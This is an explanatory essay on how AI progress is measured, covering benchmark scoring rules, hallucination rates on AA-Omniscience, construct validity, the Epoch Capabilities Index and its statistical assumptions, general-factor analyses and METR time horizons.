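# Measuring progress in AI when capability, usefulness, honesty and rigour diverge

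## What it means to measure progress in AI

Measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means comparing systems, usually a new one with earlier ones, and judging whether the new one is better. Most systems that people compare today are language models, programs that write text in reply to text. The usual method is to give every model the same tests. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and buyers use them to choose one. This method depends on the tests measuring what people mean by "better". But people mean several things by the word, and a model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

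OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models from all the large developers, ran it before release and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). The model led the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests, by three points. On one of those tests, AA-Omniscience, which measures factual knowledge, it answered more questions correctly than any other model. But of the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer to 86% instead of saying that it did not know. The figure for Claude Opus 4.7, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was 36%.

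GPT-5.5 recalled more facts than its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and was slightly less likely to give a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. It also cost about 20% more to run through the index, because OpenAI had doubled the price per token (a fragment of text, often part of a word) while the model needed about 40% fewer tokens. In *Introducing GPT-5.5*, OpenAI argued for the model partly on the grounds that it did better work with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Whether it is better than its rivals depends on the user. Someone who can check each answer in seconds gains from a model that recalls more facts, while someone who can't check may be better off with one that recalls fewer and leaves more questions unanswered.

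### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes which fragment is likely to come next, and it produces whole answers by repeating that step. The computation depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts them by training the model, first on an enormous body of text and later on examples and feedback that push it towards following instructions. Because no programmer writes the answers or the rules behind them, nobody can tell from a model's design what it is able to do, and people have to test it to find out.

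A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that GPT-5.5 did poorly on, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A model has to answer them from memory, without a search tool.

A score is the number that a scoring rule produces from a model's answers, so the same answers can receive different scores under different rules. *AA-Omniscience* reports accuracy, which is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and a net score from −100 to 100, which penalizes wrong answers but not unanswered questions. In the April 2026 standings on Artificial Analysis' results page, GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy but third on the net score for the same answers, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7.

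Whoever writes a scoring rule decides what counts as doing well. Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AutomationBench-AA, a test in which models carry out tasks across simulated business software. A model normally earns the percentage of a task's objectives that it completes, but it earns nothing for the task if it breaks any condition it had to preserve.

A model only turns input into output. To test it, the tester needs a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools used to run the model. For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of simulated office projects, the harness consists of a sealed computer with no internet access, a tool for running commands and a limit of 500 turns. Choices like these can change a score even when the model stays the same. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, Artificial Analysis used to stop each program after 60 seconds.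 It raised the limit to 300 seconds in September 2026 because correct but slow programs had been failing. Other limits seem to matter less. The firm's caps on the number of turns in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, mostly cut off models that were stuck in a loop, and the firm found no consistent effect on performance.

### From the score to what people care about

By early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%, according to Artificial Analysis' results page. The score is meant to measure broad and reliable factual knowledge, but a hospital pharmacist cares about whether the dose on the label is right. Using the score to judge whether the model will get the dose right takes two inferences, first from the score to factual knowledge and then from factual knowledge to the dose, and either can fail while the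 other holds.

The revision shows that a model's score can change when its knowledge does not. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, and most models then scored lower, though they knew as much as before. Although the pharmacist would let the model look up the dose, Jackson and colleagues argue that what a model has in memory remains a key determinant of its usefulness, at least until smaller models have enough knowledge and skill with tools to handle real tasks. This is a reasonable argument, but the benchmark does not measure whether the models improve anyone's work.

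Psychologists call a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety, a construct. Construct validity is how well a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. A spelling test has fair construct validity as a test of literacy but very little as a test of intelligence.

Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool over more than twenty collections of benchmarks to find where validity fails. Often the tasks cover only a small part of the quality being measured. A search for Python programming items returned far more results than the same search for Go, so a high score for "programming" may largely be a score for Python. Two tests of the same thing can also contradict each other. The models that ranked highest on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank nearly last on items that asked them to complete a passage. At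 least one of those rankings must reflect something besides knowledge of Hinduism, perhaps skill with the format or noise, but we can't tell which ranking is at fault from the reversal alone.

Progress is harder to measure when specialists disagree about what the quality being measured is. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop where researchers showed how far they agreed with provocative statements about AI. They had almost no consensus on how to define "reasoning" in an AI system, or on whether such a trait exists in one at all. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the organisers, warned of what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, treating two different things as one because they share a name. A puzzle that people solve by reasoning might require only pattern recognition from a model. His co-organiser Angelina Wang concluded that current benchmarks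 test specific tasks and knowledge well but underlying traits badly.

A firm that wants invoices processed can test models on invoices without settling what reasoning is, and narrow claims are much easier to validate than broad ones. But the claim that AI in general has progressed is broad, and invoice scores support it only if they also indicate how well models do other work.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

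A model's capability is the best it can do when well set up, while its tendencies are what it ordinarily does. The two can differ, just as a driver who can park in a tight space may still regularly take up two spaces.

Capability and tendencies call for different tests. To measure capability, a tester should look for the set-up that gets the most out of the model, which need not be the most expensive one. The testing firm Vals.ai ran Claude Opus 5 on a programming benchmark at five levels of effort, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The model scored 89.8% at "high" and 88.4% at "max", where it tended to write more complicated programs with more mistakes. Testing only at "max" would have slightly underrated the model. To measure tendencies, a tester should leave the settings as an ordinary user would have them.

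Many scores reflect both a model's capability and its tendencies. Any current model can produce the words "I don't know", but how often it does so is mainly a tendency, although picking the right moments takes some skill. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.2% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. The share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 therefore gave about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones. A model with no new knowledge could produce the same figures by guessing more often, with half of the extra guesses correct. A model with some new knowledge and some worse guesses could also produce them. The rise in accuracy looks like a gain in capability, but it is not enough on its own to tell which explanation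 is right.

### What the numbers allow

Scores also differ in how much arithmetic they allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the winner may have been ahead by a second or by ten minutes. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same everywhere, but the zero is a convention. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a true zero, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one.

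Accuracy is a ratio scale if it measures the number of questions answered correctly, since sixty right answers are twice as many as thirty. As a measure of knowledge, it may be only ordinal, because the last few questions on a test can be far harder than the first few. Other scores have a zero that somebody chose. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis computes chess-style ratings, largely from head-to-head comparisons of the models' work, and converts them for its index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25 and a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5, which looks like twice the ability. If the firm didn't subtract 500, the same two models would score 0.5 and 0.75. Claims that one model is "twice as intelligent" as another generally depend on a choice like this.

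A measure that becomes a target also tends to stop being a good measure. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The same thing happens when schools drill pupils for an examination. AI developers know which benchmarks the public will quote and can train a model on similar tasks. Published questions can also end up in the training text by accident. In version 4.2 of its index, announced in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests that it keeps private, "to prevent gaming".

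At least one check for benchmark gaming has found no sign of it. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has both public and private questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between the net scores on the two sets, and the models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public one. Widespread training on the published questions should have raised their scores on that set. However, the check would not detect whether a developer had trained a model for this style of question in general, because that would raise both scores.

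### Four qualities that can part company

Capability is what a model can do when it tries and is well set up. Usefulness is how much the model helps a person with a task, after subtracting the time and effort spent checking and repairing its work. Honesty means not asserting what one believes to be false, even if that belief is mistaken. Rigour means that the steps leading to a result are sound, not just that the result is right.

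A single change to a model can raise one of these qualities and lower another because they depend on different things. For example, a model trained to write fuller answers may score higher because it covers more of the points a grader looks for, while its user has twice as much text to check. If a benchmark grades only final answers, a model can reach them by unsound steps without losing points. Honesty is the hardest of the four to measure because it depends on what the model believes. GPT-5.5's wrong answers were not lies if the model in some sense believed them, and counting those answers cannot show whether it did.

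Even the few numbers that Artificial Analysis publishes show the qualities moving separately. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 took the lead on the Intelligence Index in July 2026 with 61 points, five more than Claude Opus 4.8, but that the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right rose by 14 points to 50%. In March 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 48 on the index when the leaders stood at 57, but it set a record for not making up answers, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

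The same model can lead on both measures, however. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index score and the highest net score on AA-Omniscience in the autumn of 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). PYMNTS later reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 had since taken the lead on the index with 65 points. Tom's Hardware also called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, or make things up. On the benchmark's own page, however, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate. It gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 11% for Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, so a different model led the benchmark on each of net score, hallucination rate and accuracy.

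## Capability as a single score

A weighted average such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index works best when every model has taken the same tests, which is hardly possible over several years. Every leading model now gets nearly full marks on the tests that separated the leading models of 2023, and those older models would have scored near zero on a test hard enough to separate today's. Schools have a similar problem when two classes sit different examinations. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of educational testing, deals with it by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. If some pupils answered questions from both examinations, their results can be used to compare the two classes.

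Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, applies this idea to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index. This capability index gives each model a single number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five authors work there.

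### How the index works

The method rests on one formula:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m,b) is the predicted score of model m on benchmark b, between 0% and 100%. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. It is steep if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one of them can do most of the others, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

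On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 3, a model's expected score is σ(3 × (capability − 2.5)). Ho and colleagues put GPT-5, at its high effort setting, at a capability of 2.65, so it should score σ(0.45), or about 61%. They put GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at 1.77, so it should score σ(−2.19), or about 10%. On a much easier benchmark, with difficulty 0 and the same slope, both models should score above 99%. The same gap in capability produces a difference of 51 percentage points on the hard benchmark and less than half a point on the easy one.

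Ho and colleagues could not observe the capabilities, difficulties or slopes, so they inferred them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all at once to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The program can compare two models that share no benchmarks, as long as other models link the benchmarks each was tested on.

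Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, because the differences between them stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit. In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with degrees Celsius, the zero is arbitrary, so these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie the scale to anything outside them, but that this makes the result harder to interpret.

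Epoch AI has changed its method since the paper was published. According to its *Methodology*, it now fits the index with Bayesian statistics, which give each model a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate. It refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the index uses a model's highest score on a benchmark when it has several, for example from different levels of effort. This suits a measure of what a model can do when it is well set up. It also slightly favours models that people have tested in many settings, since each extra run is another chance at a lucky score.

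The choice of benchmarks matters more. The formula uses a model's average score on each benchmark, not its answers to single questions, so splitting one benchmark into two halves and entering them separately would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions were the same. Ho and colleagues point this out, and they think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. When they dropped benchmarks at random, a hundred times, the estimated pace of progress hardly changed (a median of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set). This suggests that no single benchmark affects the estimate much, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the lean, because random selections from a collection that leans towards mathematics will usually lean the same way.

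### Evidence for a single dimension

The formula gives each model only one ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, and say they chose it because it was the simplest version to try. It could still be a good approximation. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the others, one number contains most of the information in the full table of scores.

One way to check whether capability can be treated as a single score is to compute rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. A value of 1 means the same order on both, and 0 means no relation. Epoch AI computed them for every pair of 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. (The notes on method swap these last two figures and count 15 benchmarks,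 apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

Principal component analysis summarises all the benchmarks at once. With two benchmarks, the method can be shown on a chart with one dot per model, with mathematics scores on the horizontal axis and coding scores on the vertical axis. If the two scores rise together, the dots form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the line along the length of the cloud. A model's position on that line is a weighted sum of its two scores, and it captures most of the variation in them. The second component runs across the cloud at right angles to the first, and it shows whether a model is stronger in mathematics or in coding than its overall level would suggest. With thirty benchmarks the cloud has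 thirty dimensions and can't be drawn, but the arithmetic is the same. Each further component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation in scores. With at least 18 benchmarks in the data, an average component would have captured less than 6%. The first component's weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model's score on it is close to a plain average of its benchmark scores. For example, the weight was 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software. Most models had not taken every test, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar entries. This may have inflated the first component's share by making the scores look more orderly than they really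 are.

Other data sets show a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, to Artificial Analysis's results for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from models using tools to carry out tasks, gives each model a single ability score based on its successes and failures on individual tasks. The resulting ranking agreed with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 74 models, though the two used different mixes of benchmarks.

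Much of this agreement may arise because later models tend to be better at nearly everything. Two benchmarks that cover models released over a long period will therefore rank them in a similar order, even if the skills they test have little to do with each other. Epoch AI gives the example of results that run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would put those two in the same order.

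### Evidence for more than one

The formula's errors are a good place to look for other abilities, because a model that beats its prediction on every coding test must have some ability that its single number doesn't capture. On average, the predictions of Ho and colleagues account for 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic works harder on code and Google on tasks with images.

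In the Epoch AI analysis, the second principal component gave high positive weights to tests of operating a computer and doing simulated office work, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The analyst first described it as something like "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and perhaps bad at mathematics too. A colleague said the description fitted Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". But the component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with what random data of the same shape would produce. Part of the reason to take it seriously is that it fits Anthropic's known interest in coding.

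Epoch AI has separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity to capture differences in a model's capability between fields. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. A highly specialised model can get a low general score and still be excellent in its own field.

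Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, asked whether the general factor has weakened over time. The "G" alludes to *g*, the general intelligence that psychologist Charles Spearman proposed after noticing in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In people, the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer found that it accounted for 90% across 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks. He then subtracted from each benchmark score the score that the model's release date would predict, and the first component still accounted for 77%. So the general factor is not merely the result of later models being better.

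Krakauer also compared models within two periods short enough for release date to matter little. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released between April and September 2024. He attributes the fall to developers taking different approaches after a period in which they had all relied on larger models and more data. That may be right, but each period has only seven models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods, and as models approach full marks on a test, the real differences between their scores shrink, which would by itself weaken the correlations. The figure was lower still, at 64%, for models released after September 2024, but it is based on only four models and a set of four benchmarks. No second component passed the test against randomly shuffled data in any of his analyses.

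Krakauer also makes a claim that the evidence supports less well. After subtracting the first component, he found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, and he reads this as a sign that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so once it is gone, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a score above zero on one benchmark requires scores below zero on others. With five benchmarks, this forces an average correlation of roughly −0.25, whatever the models are like, and Krakauer reports −0.24. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate science, and school arithmetic with writing short programs, which this constraint does not explain.

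Model size is another possible source of the general factor. Larger models, those with more weights, do better on almost every task, and standard factor analysis takes no account of this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, analysed results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of test results. It found that the dominant factor produced by standard factor analysis looked like a stand-in for size. Similarly, if children aged five to fifteen all took the same set of tests, their results would show a strong general factor that mostly reflected age.

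In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some room for error in each score. This model described the data more economically than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted results on tasks outside the original set better than an existing method based on the principal components of benchmark scores. These results show that a strong first component can appear without anyone having isolated an ability. They don't show that general ability is an illusion, since larger models may really be more able in general, just as older children are. Using the method also requires knowing the size of each model, which the developers of most leading models keep secret.

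### Four abilities, or eighteen

In the summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four abilities per model. They wanted to place people on the same scale and could not do it with one number, because most people solve simple visual puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse. Each benchmark now has four weights, one for each ability, and the predicted score depends on the weighted sum, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities after the tests that draw on them most: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks with tools), and "legacy QA" (old question-and-answer tests).

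This version predicted held-back scores far better than a single number did. However, the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test taker and benchmark, and at first repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The fourth ability may be little more than the age of the tests, since nobody had run a recent model on the benchmarks that define it most clearly. Some of the need for extra dimensions also comes from the people in the data, who differ from the models far more than the models differ from each other.

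In a 2026 *Nature* paper, the ADeLe Team objects to inferring abilities from differences in models' scores. Factor analysis can only find abilities on which the models in the data differ. If every model in a group can read English, reading will never show up as a factor, however much the tests depend on it. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks. The results therefore change with the group of models, which in AI changes every few months. The team points to earlier studies that found one, two and three factors. It also objects to the Epoch Capabilities Index because a model's position depends on which other models and benchmarks are included in the fit.

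ADeLe starts instead from a list of 18 dimensions defined in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. Experts helped write a scale for each dimension to rate how much of it a task demands. For example, a question might need a lot of chemistry and very little logic. The team rated the tasks on these scales, then looked at how often each of 15 models succeeded at each level of demand. The resulting profile shows how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks demand more of each dimension.

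These profiles can predict whether a model will solve kinds of task that were not used to build the predictor. Given one task that a model solved and one that it failed, the predictor gave the solved task the higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The same ratings can be used to check benchmarks by comparing what a benchmark is supposed to measure with what its tasks require. Nine of the 14 benchmarks the team examined, including sets of questions from the SAT and the LSAT (two American admissions tests), scored 0% on its measure of validity.

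ADeLe gives more detail about where a model fails than a single index can. But having eighteen scales doesn't show that there are eighteen separate abilities. If models' scores rose on all the scales together, one number would rank the models just as well. The 15 models are also old. The most advanced is OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the team says the first version needs updating for newer systems.

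### One underlying ability, or everything at once

Most of these studies find a strong common factor, but they do not establish why it exists. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one does nothing for the rest, but scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

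The history of the field has support for each. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word in text from the web, yet they beat specialised programs at one language task after another. Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic worked on coding with tools and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on practice tasks for particular industries, which would make little sense if training on some tasks improved models at all the others. But this isn't decisive either, because practice in one industry might help in others.

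Ho and colleagues ran a check that bears on the question, although they designed it to detect the gaming of benchmarks. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that at least one large developer had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. If developers had improved their models only on the tests they report, the first estimate should be much higher. It was higher by 0.12 units, or between two and three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large. Improvement seems to extend to tests that developers have no obvious reason to train for. But training on code in general would raise scores on every coding test, reported or not, so the result is stronger evidence against narrow training for particular benchmarks than against the contingent world.

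Krakauer describes a third possibility, from an old objection to Spearman by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. If the mind has thousands of small skills and every test draws on a large mix of them, any two tests will share many skills. Scores on them will then rise together even though no single general ability exists. Language models could work this way. They learn from largely the same text, and a mathematics problem and a legal question both require a model to follow instructions and keep track of a long passage.

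Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores still follow the general factor on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on. They should if the factor reflects a deep, general ability, but not if it is contingent on what developers choose to train for. Outsiders can't easily run this test because they don't know what is in the training data, and so can't tell what counts as unusual for a model. Well-known benchmarks are also a biased sample, since a test attracts attention when leading models do badly on it.

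A more direct test would be a training experiment. A developer could take two copies of the same model, give one extra training in a single field, such as accounting, and test both on unrelated fields as well. Broad gains would be evidence for the deep world, while gains only in accounting would be evidence for the contingent one. Comparing finished models from different companies gives weaker evidence because the companies differ in many other ways.

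The answer matters most for work that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a higher index is a good reason to expect better results on such work. In the contingent world, the index can keep rising as long as developers can pay for the training behind each gain, but tasks nobody has trained for stay as hard as before.

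## What a higher score does and does not show

People use the rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index to judge how fast AI is improving, whether or not a single ability lies behind it. Two popular charts give very different impressions of that speed. The leading scores on the index climb in a roughly straight line, a little steeper since 2024. The time horizon, which the research organisation METR uses to express a model's ability as a length of human working time, curves upwards ever more sharply. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that the two charts show nearly the same picture on different vertical scales, and that neither scale measures capability itself.

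### The argument about the y-axis

Anyone who says that progress is speeding up, or that a new model was a big leap, is comparing the sizes of gaps between scores. That requires an interval scale, not just a ranking of the models.

The next premise is that a score only loosely linked to what people care about can show which of two is better, but not by how much. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that she is 50% better. The size of a difference is meaningful when the link is tighter, as it is in sprinting. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because time over a short distance is nearly what people mean by speed. AI benchmark scores are not linked that closely to capability.

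Epoch AI's index has this problem too, even though it doesn't use raw scores, because the sizes of its gaps depend on the logistic curve that Epoch AI assumes when it fits the index. On that curve, with a slope of 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% puts it level and 88% puts it two units above. The rise from 50% to 88% therefore counts for twice as much as the rise from 27% to 50%. The choice of curve matters more near full marks. A rise from 90% to 99% is more than six times as large as one from 50% to 59% on the logistic curve, but the two are equal on a straight line. When Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, with the two fits explaining 86% and 87% of the variation.

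Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranking, and another reasonable curve would change the details more than the overall picture. He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark can have a curve of its own shape, the fit cannot separate improvements in the models from changes in the tests, and the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

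Even a perfect interval scale might measure the wrong thing. Suppose researchers found a set of benchmarks with identical slopes. One unit of capability would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on all of them, so the unit would have a fixed meaning. But it would only measure success on benchmark questions, and equal gains in the score would differ greatly in value. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time may be as useless as one that is right half the time, while a system that finds a scientific breakthrough on one attempt in a hundred could already be transformative.

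If these premises hold, claims about speed and acceleration depend partly on how the index is assumed to relate to capability, since stretching the vertical axis unevenly can turn any rising series into a straight line or a curve that bends either way. Claims about order and delay do not depend on this assumption. If one company's model reaches an index value in June that a rival's model reached in January, it is five months behind on every scale that keeps the models in the same order. Lewis also concedes that people can roughly compare some gaps, and that capability is surely closer to linear in the index than in its 250th power. How much the plausible scales differ matters in practice, but there is very little evidence outside the benchmarks to settle it.

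### How new benchmarks can bend the trend

Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. They also have to decide how much the questions should vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off for a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally hard, the test detects small differences between models near that level and almost none elsewhere. If they range from easy to hard, the test covers more models but measures each one less precisely.

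Models could improve at a steady pace while designers start to publish benchmarks whose questions are all similar in difficulty. Scores on each new benchmark would then rise quickly from near zero to near full marks. If all the benchmarks follow the logistic curve, the index's formula would give the new ones steep slopes, and the capability estimates would not be affected. If some don't, part of the effect could end up in the capability estimates, and the chart would show an acceleration that never happened. A shift towards benchmarks with a wider range of difficulty could hide a real acceleration.

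New benchmarks can also change what the index measures. Its trend steepened in 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where these models are strongest, appeared in the same period. Adding such benchmarks could raise these models' position on the index even if their abilities had not improved.

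Lewis looked for signs of this in the fitted slopes. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, and about twice as steep when he removed the penalty for extreme values. A tilt towards reasoning would produce this pattern, but so would sharper tests combined with a real acceleration. Older benchmarks may also look shallow because most of the models in the data score near full marks on them. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Ho and colleagues checked their results by dropping benchmarks at random, but this doesn't settle the question either, because a random selection still contains the same shift from old tests to new ones.

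### Epoch AI's case for its units

Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it built the index partly to reveal changes in the pace of progress. It accepts that a single value means nothing on its own, but maintains that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

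Epoch AI explains its index values by converting them into expected scores on particular benchmarks. In results from 2025, GPT-4 had an index value of 126. It had scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 had a value of 150, and scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. The 24-point difference between the models therefore corresponds to a difference in benchmark scores that anyone can check. Two models with the same value can still score differently on the same benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, each in one of its settings, both had a value of 138.6, but they scored 64% and 40% on OTIS Mock AIME.

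This is a good reason to think that the index contains real information about performance. It doesn't show that equal steps are equally impressive, and people's impressions sometimes differ from the index. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 might be twice as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been of GPT-3, although many people had found the later step less impressive. They suggest that the many models released in between made GPT-5 feel like less of a jump, or that there is too little data on the oldest models. Either could be true. But if we trust the index over people's impressions, the assumed curve is the only basis left for treating its steps as equal.

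Epoch AI can also cite its index's agreement with other measures. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

### What a time horizon is

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes on half of its attempts, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model that completes a two-hour task usually does so several times faster than the expert would.

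METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. In symbols:

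P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. This is the index's formula with log h replacing capability and log t replacing difficulty. Each time log h rises by the same amount, h is multiplied by the same factor. In base 2, as log h goes from 5 to 6 to 7 to 8, the horizon goes from 32 minutes to 64, 128 and 256. Epoch AI plots capability, the counterpart of log h, and gets a roughly straight line, while METR usually plots h and gets an exponential curve. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the 20 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long.

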